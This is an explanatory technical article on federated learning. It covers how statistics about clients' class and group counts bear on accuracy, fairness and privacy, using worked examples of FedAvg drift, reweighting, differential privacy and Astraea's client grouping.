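# Using statistics about clients' data to make federated learning fairer and more accurate

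## Federated learning, skewed clients and what fairness means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the altered model to a central server. The server merges the copies and sends the result back for another round, until training ends. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and called the parties clients. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material for keyboard and photo apps, but much of it is private. By the time Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) surveyed the field in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Google was training its Gboard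 keyboard this way and Apple was doing the same with its QuickType keyboard.

Clients' data usually differ. One hospital treats mostly elderly patients and another mostly children; one person's photos are all of dogs. If the server had counts of its clients' examples by class or demographic group, it could try to compensate, for instance by giving more weight to clients with rare data. But the server has no access to the data, so clients would have to send the counts, and these can reveal information about the people in the data.

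### One round of training

The standard method, FedAvg (short for Federated Averaging), starts from a model whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, form a vector w. In each round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them w. Each chosen client k splits its nₖ examples into small batches. For every batch b it nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch:

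w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of error, ∇ℓ is its gradient, and η sets the size of the step. The client passes over its data one or more times, ends up with its own version wₖ, and returns it. The server then takes a weighted average to get the new model w′:

w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where n is the number of examples that the averaged clients hold between them. A client with 1,000 examples pulls ten times as hard as a client with 100. The weights match the goal of training, which is to minimise f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Fₖ(w), where Fₖ is the average loss on client k's data. This is just the average loss over every example in the federation. It treats all examples alike, so a class or a group with few examples has little influence on the result, whichever clients hold them.

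If every client takes one step using all its data, averaging their models gives the same result as one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. FedAvg saves communication by letting clients take many steps between averages. McMahan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 99% accuracy. With the digits shuffled evenly among 100 clients, FedAvg needed 20 rounds and the one-step version needed 626. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, FedAvg needed 229 rounds and the one-step version 483. The saving was smaller with the skewed data because many local steps move each client's model towards fitting only that client's data.

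### Phones and hospitals

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other devices, possibly billions of them. A typical round uses between 50 and 5,000, and 5% or more of those drop out before the round ends. Any one phone will probably take part only once, and the server has no persistent identifier for it. Cross-silo learning joins a few organisations, such as hospitals, typically between 2 and 100. They are almost always reachable and can take part in every round. A server can therefore store each hospital's class counts and reuse them in every round, whereas with phones it would have to request the counts each time from clients it doesn't recognise.

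Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, point out that phone users both supply the data and are affected by the model, whereas banks and hospitals use the model to make decisions about their customers and patients. A phone's class counts describe one person's habits, while a hospital's describe thousands of patients and may also be a business secret.

### Kinds of skew

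Data are i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") when every example is a separate draw from the same source. Clients with non-i.i.d. data draw from different sources. *Astraea* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which presents a system that rebalances federated training, divides the resulting problems into three kinds. Size imbalance means that some clients hold more data than others. Global imbalance means that some classes are more common than others in all clients' data combined, as some letters are in English text. What the paper calls "local imbalance" means that clients' data follow different distributions, as images from cameras in a school and cameras in the wild do.

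That last label can be confusing because it more naturally describes uneven classes on one client, which is what it will mean from here on. The distinction matters because clients with uneven classes can still be alike. If every client holds 90% cats and 10% dogs, each is locally imbalanced, but they all have the same class distribution. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Solans and colleagues, 2024) also separates skew within a client from skew between clients, and reports that researchers have not agreed on how to classify or measure either.

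A small federation makes the terms concrete. Four clients hold 500 examples each, in four classes:

| Client | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| B | 300 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| C | 300 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| D | 0 | 350 | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 150 | 50 | 2,000 |

The clients have no size imbalance, so FedAvg gives each a weight of one quarter. All four have local imbalance. There is also global imbalance, since class 1 has twenty times as many examples as class 4. *GTAFL*, a 2026 method for medical images, uses this ratio of the largest class total to the smallest as its "imbalance factor". The rows are the client profiles and the bottom line gives the totals. You cannot work out the profiles from the totals alone. For example, you cannot tell from the total for class 4 that D holds all of its examples.

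Clients can have imbalanced data individually even when their combined data is balanced. Two clients with counts (500, 0) and (0, 500) each have only one class, but their totals are even. The combined data can also be imbalanced when clients don't differ from one another. A hundred clients could all share the mix in the bottom line of the table, and their data would then be i.i.d. but still short of class 4.

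Whether global imbalance is a fault depends on the target distribution, the mix of classes on which the model is meant to do well. A model that always recognises classes 1 and 2 but never recognises 3 and 4 scores 90% on data with the federation's own mix and 50% on a test set with equal numbers of each class. *GTAFL* treats the test mix as unknown, so classes that are rare in training may be common in use.

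Class counts fully describe how clients differ only under label shift, where class proportions vary from client to client but the examples within a class look alike everywhere. Avent and colleagues give the example of kangaroos, which live only in Australia or in zoos, so how often they appear in a phone's photos depends on where the phone is. Their survey also lists cases where label shift doesn't hold, and in these cases two clients can have identical class counts but very different data. For example, parked cars are covered in snow in some places and not in others, so the same class looks different. The same sentence can also strike one reader as friendly and another as rude, so the same input has different labels.

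Clients' data can also be skewed in group membership. For example, a bank may draw most of its customers from one racial group. Two clinics may each have 50 sick patients and 50 healthy ones, but 45 of the sick patients are women at the first clinic and 45 are men at the second. The clinics' class counts are the same, but group-and-label counts show the difference because they record the number of examples for each pairing, such as "woman, sick".

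### Measuring the distance between two mixes

To say how skewed a client is, one needs a distance between two distributions. Much of this literature uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the first mix gives class i a share pᵢ and the second gives it qᵢ, then

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

with empty classes in P contributing nothing. The divergence is zero when the mixes are equal and grows as P puts weight where Q has little. It is not symmetric. Measured from client A to an even mix of the four classes it is finite. Measured the other way it is infinite, because A has no examples of class 3 or 4. Duan and colleagues compare clients' mixes with the even mix, the direction that stays finite.

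Against the even mix, the four clients score 0.89 (A), 0.71 (B), 0.49 (C) and 0.58 (D). Against the federation's own totals, they score 0.24, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.73. Client D is the second most balanced by the first measure and by far the most unusual by the second. A server that favoured clients close to the totals would therefore disfavour the only client holding class 4, while one that favoured clients close to an even mix would favour it. Which reference to use depends on the target distribution.

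### Three things called fairness

Papers on federated learning use the word "fairness" for several properties. One is similar accuracy across classes. *FedLTLib*, a 2026 benchmark for federations in which a few classes dominate, found that overall accuracy can hide failure on the rare classes. With an imbalance factor of 100, FedAvg's accuracy on the rare classes of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, was often close to zero, while its accuracy on the common ones was moderately good. *Client and Training Data Selection for Computationally Efficient Synchronized Federated Learning* (2026) calls this property "per-class fairness". On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, its method reached 42.3% accuracy overall and 15.3% on its ten worst classes, compared with 38.0% and 6.8% for a rival method. These CIFAR-100 figures come from a single run of each method.

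Another kind of fairness is even accuracy across clients. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) measures it partly by the variance of accuracy across devices. Under label shift, a client's accuracy is the average of the model's class accuracies, weighted by the client's class shares. The model that knows only classes 1 and 2 therefore scores 100% at A and B, 90% at C and 70% at D. A model equally accurate on every class would be equally accurate at every client. The converse is not true. If all four clients had the federation's overall mix of classes, the model would score 90% at each, and comparing clients would not reveal that class 4 was lost.

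Group fairness means that a model gives similar rates of favourable predictions, or of errors, to groups of people defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, found 48 papers devoted to it by March 2025. The survey distinguishes group fairness from uniform accuracy across clients, and from fairness in choosing clients for a round and in rewarding them for their contribution. Let Y be the true label and Ŷ the prediction, where 1 is the favourable value of each, and let G be 0 or 1 for the two groups. Three definitions of group fairness are common.

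- Statistical parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1). Both groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = 1). Among those who deserve the favourable prediction, both groups get it at the same rate.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1. This adds the same demand for those who do not deserve it.

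In practice researchers report the gap between the two sides, with zero as the ideal.

Equal accuracy across groups and clients does not guarantee statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. For example, a model might assess loan applications from 100 women and 100 men, of whom 50 in each group would repay. It refuses ten women who would repay, approves ten men who would not, and gets everyone else right. It is 90% accurate for women, for men, for those who would repay and for those who would not. If two banks each have half of every kind of applicant and half of the errors, it is also 90% accurate at both banks. But it approves 40% of women and 60% of men, which violates statistical parity. It also approves 80% of the women who would repay and all of the men who would, which violates both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

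The definitions also conflict. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the source of equalized odds, notes that a perfect predictor always satisfies that criterion. But suppose 80 of the 100 men would repay and still only 50 of the 100 women. A perfect predictor then approves 80% of men and 50% of women, which violates statistical parity by 30 points. A lender could restore parity at 50% by refusing 30 men who would repay, but this would violate equal opportunity, since only 50 of the 80 creditworthy men would get loans, compared with all 50 creditworthy women. Anyone who plans to use group counts to repair unfairness has to decide first which of these gaps to close.

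The many image experiments in this field provide only indirect evidence about group fairness. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning and found that most split an existing dataset into artificial clients, and that fewer than 10% tested their fairness methods on data from the field where they would be used. They object that a rare class becomes a stand-in for a disadvantaged group. The objection is sound, because a model's ability to recognise a rare letter is not evidence of how it treats women and men.

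### Local and global fairness

In a federation, each group criterion comes in two versions. Global fairness applies the formula to all clients' data together. Local fairness applies it at each client separately, so that statistical parity at client k reads

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, client k) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, client k)

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, use two lending cases to show that a model can be locally fair without being globally fair, and the reverse. In one case, 90% of applicants at the first bank are women and 90% at the second are men. The model refuses everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second. It is locally fair because neither bank treats its own women and men differently. But if each bank has 100 applicants, 10 of the 100 women get loans and 90 of the 100 men do, so the model is not globally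 fair.

In the second case, both banks have equal numbers of women and men. The model approves every man and no women at one bank, and every woman and no men at the other. Each sex has an overall approval rate of 50%, so the model is globally fair even though it discriminates completely at each bank. Equal shares of women and men at every client are therefore not enough to make global and local fairness agree. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021) note in *FairFed* that the two do agree when the whole distribution is the same at every client.

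*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that, for suitably chosen measures, local unfairness and the differences between clients together set an upper limit on global unfairness. A locally fair model is therefore more reliably fair globally when the clients are similar.

A regulator looking at a whole market cares about the global fairness gap, while a hospital that uses the model on its own patients is responsible for the local one. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FedFACT*, cite legal requirements on individual hospitals as a reason to control both. They extend the definitions to more than two classes by comparing, for each class, the rate at which a group receives that prediction with the rate for everyone. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lets each client set its own tolerance for violations of equalized odds, alongside one for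 the whole federation. Local gaps can't be measured at a client with no members of one group, so Ezzeldin and colleagues use the client's accuracy instead in such cases.

### Tools for keeping counts private

Two separate worries arise when a server asks for counts: what the server sees along the way, and what the published result reveals. Differential privacy addresses the result. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit, and any set S of possible outputs,

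P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

δ is a small allowance for failure, which the simplest version sets to zero. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. When δ is zero, one unit can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11 if ε = 0.1, and at most 2.72 if ε = 1.

The usual way to meet this condition for counts is to add Laplace noise, random numbers whose probability density falls off as exp(−|x| / b) on either side of zero. If one unit can change the counts by at most Δ in total, setting b = Δ / ε is enough. The amount of noise therefore depends on what the unit is. If it is one record, adding or removing it changes one class count by 1. At ε = 1 the noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, small enough that the federation's 50 examples of class 4 remain visible. If the unit is a whole client with up to 500 records, Δ is 500 and the standard deviation rises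 to about 707, which hides the totals for classes 3 and 4. The same noise would have little effect in a federation of a million phones, where the totals would be much larger than those from four hospitals.

The server can add the noise if clients trust it with their true counts. Otherwise, each client adds noise to its counts before sending them, which leaves far more noise in the total.

Three cryptographic tools can limit what the server sees during the computation. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' values. It belongs to a wider family called secure multiparty computation, in which several parties jointly compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn nothing except the output. Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but the system's designers must still decide who holds the key.

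None of the three limits what the answer itself reveals. With secure aggregation, the server in the example would receive the total (1,000, 800, 150, 50) but no client's row. But if A, B and C also learned that total and shared their counts with each other, they could subtract those counts to get D's exactly.

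## When differences between clients do harm, and which counts help

Collecting counts reduces clients' privacy somewhat, so it matters whether the differences between clients damage the model. In the simplest form of federated training, these differences do no damage.

### One step each

Suppose every client takes part in the round and takes a single step using all its data. Client k then returns wₖ = w − η∇Fₖ(w), and the server's weighted average is

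Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ = w − η Σₖ (nₖ / n) ∇Fₖ(w) = w − η∇f(w)

The right-hand side is exactly the step that one computer would take if it held all the examples. McMahan and colleagues built FedAvg from this equality, which holds however the examples are divided among the clients. In the four-client federation, moving all the class 4 examples from D to A would not change the new model. If clients use random batches instead of all their data, the equality holds on average.

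Skew between clients therefore does no harm by itself. The model performs the same as one trained centrally, but class 4 still makes up only 50 of the 2,000 training examples.

*What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (Patel, Stich and colleagues, 2026) compares FedAvg with a version in which clients compute all their gradients at the shared model. That version removes any disagreement caused by local training, but it is slow because each round moves the model only once. For convex problems (those without separate valleys to get stuck in), part of the error shrinks only in proportion to the number of rounds, however much computing the clients do in between. Practical systems therefore let clients take many steps in each round. They also train with only some of the clients in each round and may use the model on data with a different mix from the pooled data, and each of these three practices can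 do harm.

### Several local steps

A model with one parameter is enough to show the effect of local steps. Let client k's loss be Fₖ(w) = aₖ(w − uₖ)² / 2. The client's best value is uₖ, and the curvature aₖ sets how steeply its loss rises on either side. Each step multiplies the distance to uₖ by (1 − ηaₖ), so after H steps the client has

wₖ = uₖ + (1 − ηaₖ)ᴴ (w − uₖ)

Take two clients of equal size, one with u = 0 and a = 1, the other with u = 10 and a = 9. Their average loss is lowest at w = 9, close to the second client's best value, because that client's loss rises faster as w moves away from it. With η = 0.1, FedAvg settles at 9 if clients take one step per round, at 7.1 if they take five and at 5.3 if they take twenty. With more steps it approaches 5, because each client nearly reaches its own best value before the server averages, and the average no longer reflects whose loss is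 steeper.

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls this client drift. It proves that drift can slow FedAvg whenever clients take two or more local steps, even if every client takes part and uses all its data. Smaller steps reduce the drift but also slow training. In the paper's method, also called SCAFFOLD, each client corrects its steps using an estimate of how its direction differs from the overall one. The method needs no class counts, but clients must store the estimate between rounds, so it is little use for phones that take part only once.

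If both clients in the example had the same curvature, FedAvg would settle at 5 for any number of steps, and 5 would be the right answer. So clients' best models can differ greatly without harming the average. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) gives an example of the reverse, in which two clients have the same best model but their local updates still diverge because their curvatures differ. Patel and colleagues proved that FedAvg beats the shared-model version on convex problems if, among other conditions, clients differ little enough in curvature and in their gradients at the best overall model.

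Under label shift, class counts bear directly on drift. Write Sₖ(y) for the share of class y at client k, S(y) for its share of the pooled data, and ℓ_y(w) for the model's average loss on examples of that class. A client's loss is then a weighted sum of class losses, Fₖ(w) = Σ_y Sₖ(y) ℓ_y(w), a form that *WHERE to Generate Matters* (2026) also uses. Subtracting the same expression for the pooled data gives

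∇Fₖ(w) − ∇f(w) = Σ_y (Sₖ(y) − S(y)) ∇ℓ_y(w)

Clients' gradients differ only because their class shares differ. Client A has no examples of class 4, so its local steps can lower its loss by making the model less likely to predict that class, and none of A's data counteracts this. *Class imbalance in Federated Learning* (Xiao, 2025) describes the result as catastrophic forgetting of minority classes during local training.

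### How large the loss can be

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, connected class shares to the size of the drift. They measured each client's skew by the earth mover's distance, which in general is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. In their version it is

dₖ = Σ_y |Sₖ(y) − S(y)|

The four clients score 0.6 (A), 0.2 (B), 0.25 (C) and 1.0 (D). Zhao and colleagues then compared FedAvg's parameters with those of a model trained centrally from the same starting point, and called the gap weight divergence. They proved that one round of H local steps adds at most

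η Σₖ (nₖ / n) dₖ (cₖ + cₖ² + … + cₖᴴ⁻¹) g

Here g is the largest gradient of any class loss, and cₖ is a factor of at least 1 that grows with the step size and with how sharply the gradients change. With H = 1 the bracket is empty and the bound is zero, consistent with the one-step equivalence. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large distance allows a large divergence but does not guarantee one.

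In their experiments, ten clients held equal shares of MNIST, CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) or a set of ten spoken keywords. When the data were shuffled evenly among clients, FedAvg did about as well as central training. With two classes per client, its accuracy was lower than central training's by 1.8 points on MNIST, 15.6 on CIFAR-10 and 15.1 on the keywords. With one class per client, the gaps were 11.3, 51.3 and 54.5 points. The often-quoted "55%" comes from the keyword result, where accuracy fell from 86.3% to 31.8%.

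These losses came from runs with small batches, which mean many local steps. Larger batches reduced the one-class loss on CIFAR-10 to 37.7 points, as expected if drift is to blame. But with the larger batches, increasing the number of local steps by making five passes over the data instead of one left the loss almost unchanged at 37.1 points, so the number of local steps can't be the whole explanation.

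Zhao and colleagues also varied the distance while keeping the classes balanced in the pooled data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 81.0% at a distance of 0 to 78.2% at 1.08, but then dropped to 73.8% at 1.44, 54.4% at 1.76 and 44.0% at 1.8, where each client has only one class.

This suggested that a small change to the clients' mixes could recover much of the loss. In a test of this idea, ten one-class clients held 40,000 CIFAR-10 images between them, and a separate shared set, balanced across classes, contained 10% as many. Adding the whole shared set to every client raised accuracy from about 44% to 74%. Sending each client a random half of it, along with a starter model trained on the full set, did almost as well. The "5% shared data" in the paper's summary refers to that half, but the server still had to hold the full 10%. Each client then had 4,000 images of its own and 2,000 shared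 ones, which cut its distance from 1.8 to 1.2. But the starter model already scored about 60% before any federated training, so we can't attribute the whole gain in this version to the more even mixes. The method also needs labelled data that the server is free to share, which class counts can't supply.

### Later evidence on drift

Clients with one class each are rare outside experiments. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) asked why FedAvg works well on many realistic tasks even though theory predicts it should do badly. They took a nearly optimal model, let clients train it locally and measured how far the average of the clients' models moved from it. The average hardly moved on FEMNIST (handwritten characters divided by writer) or on next-word prediction for Stack Overflow posts, because the clients' drifts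 almost cancelled out. For strongly convex losses, they proved that FedAvg converges as fast on differing data as on identical data when this average drift is zero. However, their measure is based on the loss over all examples, so it can be close to zero while the model does badly on a rare class.

The model's initial parameters also affect how much harm differences between clients do. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Begin?*, compared starting from random parameters with starting from a model already trained on public data. Pre-training shrank the accuracy gap between skewed and evenly divided data, and let clients make more local passes without lowering the final accuracy. It also made clients' updates more alike and reduced the largest curvature at the start of training, from 4,843 to 662 on CIFAR-10. But pre-training doesn't remove all the harm. When Zhao and colleagues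 took a pre-trained CIFAR-10 model and trained it on clients that each held a single class, its accuracy fell to 61.7%, which was still better than the 43.9% they got from a random start.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that how researchers divide a standard dataset into artificial clients affects how similar the clients' updates are. Zhao's 55 points are best read as a warning about an extreme case, and class counts can show whether a federation is close to that case.

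### Clients that miss a round

If the server picks clients at random, absences even out over time but make each round less reliable. Suppose it picks two of the four clients each time. Half of the possible pairs leave out D, and the round then has no class 4 examples. With the other pairs, class 4 makes up 5% of the data. Its share averages the correct 2.5% across rounds but is wrong in every single round. In the convergence bound of Karimireddy and colleagues, this adds an error term proportional to 1 − s/N, where s of the N clients take part, so the term is zero when all of them do. In a simulation with 16 clients, *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) found that the gap to the optimum was smallest with full participation and larger with fewer clients.

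More rounds don't help if a client's chance of taking part depends on its data. McMahan and colleagues mention that speakers of American and British English probably plug in their phones at different times. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) illustrates the problem with two clients whose best values are 0 and 100, so that the right answer is 50. Suppose the first is available in 90% of rounds and the second, independently, in 30%. The first trains alone in 63% of rounds, the second alone in 3%, and both together in 27%. If the server averages whoever is there, the model ends up on average at

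(0.63 × 0 + 0.03 × 100 + 0.27 × 50) / 0.93 ≈ 18

A server can use client profiles to detect that a round lacks a class and choose other clients, but the profiles can't describe people who never joined. *Who Trains Matters* (2026) separates the chance that a client enrols from the chance that an enrolled client takes part in a given round. Even perfect counts from enrolled clients help only with the second.

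### A target with a different mix

The one-step average follows the pooled data faithfully, which is a fault if the model's users have a different mix. Let T(y) be the share of class y in the target distribution. Under label shift, the loss on a class is the same everywhere, so the expected loss on the target, or target risk, is

R_T(w) = Σ_y T(y) ℓ_y(w) = Σ_y S(y) · [T(y) / S(y)] · ℓ_y(w)

The second form is an average over the pooled data, with each example of class y weighted by T(y) / S(y). Training on the pooled data with these weights therefore minimises the target risk. If the target is an even mix of classes, the weights in the four-client federation are 0.5, 0.625, 3.33 and 10 for classes 1 to 4, so each class counts as 500 examples.

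The server needs only the class totals and the target mix to work out these weights. It sends the same four numbers to every client, and each client multiplies its losses by them. The one-step equivalence still holds as long as clients divide by their number of examples and don't rescale the weights to average 1 locally.

Weighting can't help a class with no examples, and large weights make training noisier. The 2,000 weighted examples here have an effective sample size of 553, according to a standard formula, (Σv)² / Σv², where v is the weight of each example. Weighting also doesn't stop drift and could make it worse. Client A still has no examples of class 4, and the weights now add up to about four times as much at D as at A, so D takes much larger steps.

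*Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning* (Listo Zec, Breitholtz and Johansson, 2025) studies a case where the clients are not allowed to know the target mix, so the server weights whole client models instead. On CIFAR-10, with three classes per client, FedAvg reached 44.0% accuracy on a target with a different mix, and 85.5% when it trained on clients that all had the target's mix. The second set-up also removed the differences between the training clients, so part of that gap may be due to drift.

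### Groups

The same argument works for demographic groups if we replace classes with pairs of group and label. If ℓ_{g,y} is the loss on members of group g with label y, the target risk is Σ T(g,y) ℓ_{g,y}(w), and each example gets the weight T(g,y) / S(g,y). The argument now assumes that data from people with the same group and label is distributed the same way at every client.

To compute these weights, the server needs the number of patients with each combination of sex and health status, not just the total number of women and the total number of sick patients. Suppose 100 patients include 50 women and 50 sick people. There could be 25 sick women or 45. If the target is an equal number of patients in each combination, the weight for a sick woman would be 1 in the first case and 0.56 in the second.

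Even correct weights don't guarantee group fairness, because statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all depend on what the model predicts. Checking these criteria requires counting its predictions, which is possible only once there is a model to test.

### When the same input deserves different labels

Suppose two clients each hold 50 copies of one sentence and 50 of another. The first client's users consider the first sentence friendly and the second rude, and the second client's users think the opposite. Both clients have 50 friendly and 50 rude examples, so their profiles are identical and every class weight for an even target is 1. But a single model that sees only the sentence can get at most 100 of the 200 examples right. Giving one client more weight only changes whose users the model serves. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026)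 lists this as a separate kind of difference between clients, called "concept drift". Wang and colleagues suggest personalised models, fitted to individual clients, when the average drift is very large.

Ambiguous inputs are a milder case, and counts help with them. If a blurred image fits classes 1 and 2 equally well, class 1 is the better guess at client A, where it makes up 80% of examples, and class 2 is the better guess at client D, which has no class 1. Under label shift, the class shares fully explain this difference, and each client can use its own shares to adjust the model's predictions.

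Counts are also less useful when a class looks different from place to place, because the loss on that class then varies too. Listo Zec and colleagues suggest this as one reason the early advantage of their label-based weighting shrank during training on photographs from wildlife cameras in different locations. They also point to the many species with few photographs.

### The least information for each use

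| Use | What the server needs to receive |
|---|---|
| Weight examples to match a target mix of classes | Class totals |
| Measure how far clients' mixes are from the pooled mix, on average | Class totals, then the sum of distances that clients calculate themselves |
| Choose, group or weight clients by their class mix | Client profiles |
| Weight examples to match a target mix of groups and labels | Group-and-label totals |
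| Measure global statistical parity | Totals for each pairing of group and prediction |
| Measure global equal opportunity or equalized odds | Totals for each combination of group, label and prediction |
| Compare local fairness between clients | Each client's own fairness gap, which it can calculate from its counts |

Totals reveal less about individual clients than per-client profiles do, because the server can compute them by secure aggregation without access to any client's own counts. Secure aggregation doesn't work for choosing clients by their class mix, as Astraea does when it groups them, because the server needs each client's mix.

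Noise also distorts totals less than one client's counts, because totals are larger. If the privacy guarantee protects whole clients, the server can't get an accurate profile of any one client, because what the server sees must stay almost the same whatever data that client holds. A total over many clients can meet that guarantee and still be accurate.

Counts that include predictions carry a further privacy risk, even when only totals are shared. Class totals can be reused for many rounds if the data stay the same, but predictions change whenever the model does, so they must be counted again, and each new count reveals a little more about the same people.

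## How Astraea balances classes and groups clients

Astraea is a system for training on phones and other small devices when some classes are rare. Before training starts, each client sends the server its profile, a count of its examples in each class, and the server adds up the profiles to get the class totals. The totals determine how many extra examples of each rare class the clients create, and the profiles determine which clients train together.

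### The loss from rare classes

Duan and colleagues first measured how much different kinds of imbalance cost FedAvg. They divided images from EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten digits and letters, among 500 simulated clients, of which 25 trained in each round. The test set always had equal numbers of every class, and only the training data changed:

| Client sizes | Mix at each client | All clients' data together | Training images | Accuracy |
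|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Even | Even | 117,500 | 79.99% |
| Equal | Random | Even | 117,500 | 80.13% |
| Unequal | Random | Even | 117,500 | 81.60% |
| Unequal | Random | English letter frequencies | 117,500 | 73.68% |
| Unequal | Random | English letter frequencies | 230,752 | 75.40% |

Giving clients random mixes of classes did not reduce accuracy, and neither did giving them different amounts of data. But when the class totals across all clients followed the frequency of letters in English, accuracy fell by 7.92 percentage points, from 81.60% to 73.68%. Nearly doubling the training data recovered only 1.72 of those points. The model did worst on the six letters that are rarest in English.

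The random mixes were only mildly imbalanced. In the larger letter-frequency dataset, which Duan and colleagues used again to test Astraea, the clients' mean divergence from an even mix was 0.55, whereas a client with only one of the 47 classes would score 3.85. So the test doesn't show that local imbalance is harmless in general. Nor can we attribute the 7.92 points to federated training, because a central model trained on the same images would also see few rare letters, and Duan and colleagues didn't report how such a model performs. The simplest explanation is that the training data and test set had different class mixes.

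Their mathematical argument is broader. They compare FedAvg's parameters with those of a central model trained on data with the test set's mix. Because each client's mix differs from the test mix, they conclude that FedAvg can't reach the central model's parameters and that accuracy must suffer. This doesn't follow. If each client takes one step on all its data, the average depends only on the pooled data, however much the clients differ. The second row of the table is also evidence against the argument, since those clients had random mixes and the model lost no accuracy. The argument still supports the narrower claim that a pooled mix unlike the test mix does harm even without drift.

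### Augmenting rare classes from the totals

Astraea's first remedy is data augmentation, which means making altered copies of existing examples. For images, Astraea shifts, rotates, shears or zooms them at random. Let C_y be the total for class y and C̄ the mean of the class totals. If C_y is below C̄, every client makes

(C̄ / C_y)^α

copies of each example it holds of that class. The setting α controls how strongly the number of copies depends on rarity. Clients keep the originals, so the class total grows from C_y to C_y · [1 + (C̄ / C_y)^α].

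In the four-client federation, the totals are 1,000, 800, 150 and 50, and their mean is 500. The server therefore asks for copies of classes 3 and 4 only. The number of copies per example needn't be whole, so these totals treat it as an average:

| α | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 150 | 50 |
| 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.67 | 486 | 284 |
| 1 | 650 | 550 |
| 2 | 1,817 | 5,050 |

At α = 0.67, the largest class is 3.5 times as big as the smallest, down from 20 times. At α = 2, the rarest class becomes by far the most common. Duan and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply at that setting and recommend values between 0 and 1. They also preferred to leave some imbalance, because too many near-identical images make the model more likely to memorise them.

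The formula treats classes near the mean oddly. If the mean were 500, a class with 480 samples would count as rare and, at α = 0.67, grow to about 973, while a class with 510 would stay the same size. Multiplying the size of each rare class by (C̄ / C_y)^α, instead of adding that many copies of each sample, would avoid this jump.

Clients couldn't choose the right classes from their own counts. Client A has 400 examples of class 1 and 100 of class 2, so class 2 looks rare in A's data, although it has 800 examples across the federation. *Global Balanced Experts for Federated Long Tailed Learning* (2023) compared several standard rebalancing methods using each client's own class mix and the global one. The methods improved only slightly on FedAvg with the local mix and were more accurate with the global mix.

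Augmentation also changes each client's weight in the average. Client D holds two thirds of class 3 and all of class 4, so at α = 0.67 its dataset grows from 500 examples to about 958, which raises its weight from 25% to 37%. D also has nearly twice as many batches, so it takes nearly twice as many local steps. The extra weight helps the rare classes, but D's model can drift further during the extra steps. Client A still has no examples of class 3 or 4, because augmentation can only copy what a client already has.

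### Assigning clients to mediators

Astraea's second remedy is to group clients with complementary classes. Each group has a mediator, software that passes the model between the group's clients and can run on the server. A mediator takes at most γ clients.

The server fills one mediator at a time. It considers every client that has no group yet and picks the one that would bring the mediator's combined mix closest to an even mix:

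k = argminᵢ D(P_m + Pᵢ ‖ U)

P_m is the class mix of the clients already in the mediator, Pᵢ is the mix of candidate i, and U is the even mix. When the mediator is full, the server starts another. The rule is greedy because it takes the best available client at each step and never revisits the choice.

Suppose each mediator takes two of the four clients, and the server uses their raw counts. The first mediator is empty, so the server picks the client whose own mix is closest to even. That is C, at 0.49. Adding A to C would give a divergence of 0.64, adding B would give 0.56 and adding D would give 0.24, so D joins C. This leaves A and B for the second mediator. There are only three ways to pair four clients:

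| Pairs | Divergences | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| {C, D} and {A, B} (greedy rule) | 0.24 and 0.78 | 0.51 |
| {A, C} and {B, D} | 0.64 and 0.32 | 0.48 |
| {A, D} and {B, C} | 0.28 and 0.56 | 0.42 |

The greedy rule picks the worst pairing because it assigns both C and D, the only clients with examples of class 3, to the first mediator. Pairing the clients at random would give a slightly better mean of 0.47.

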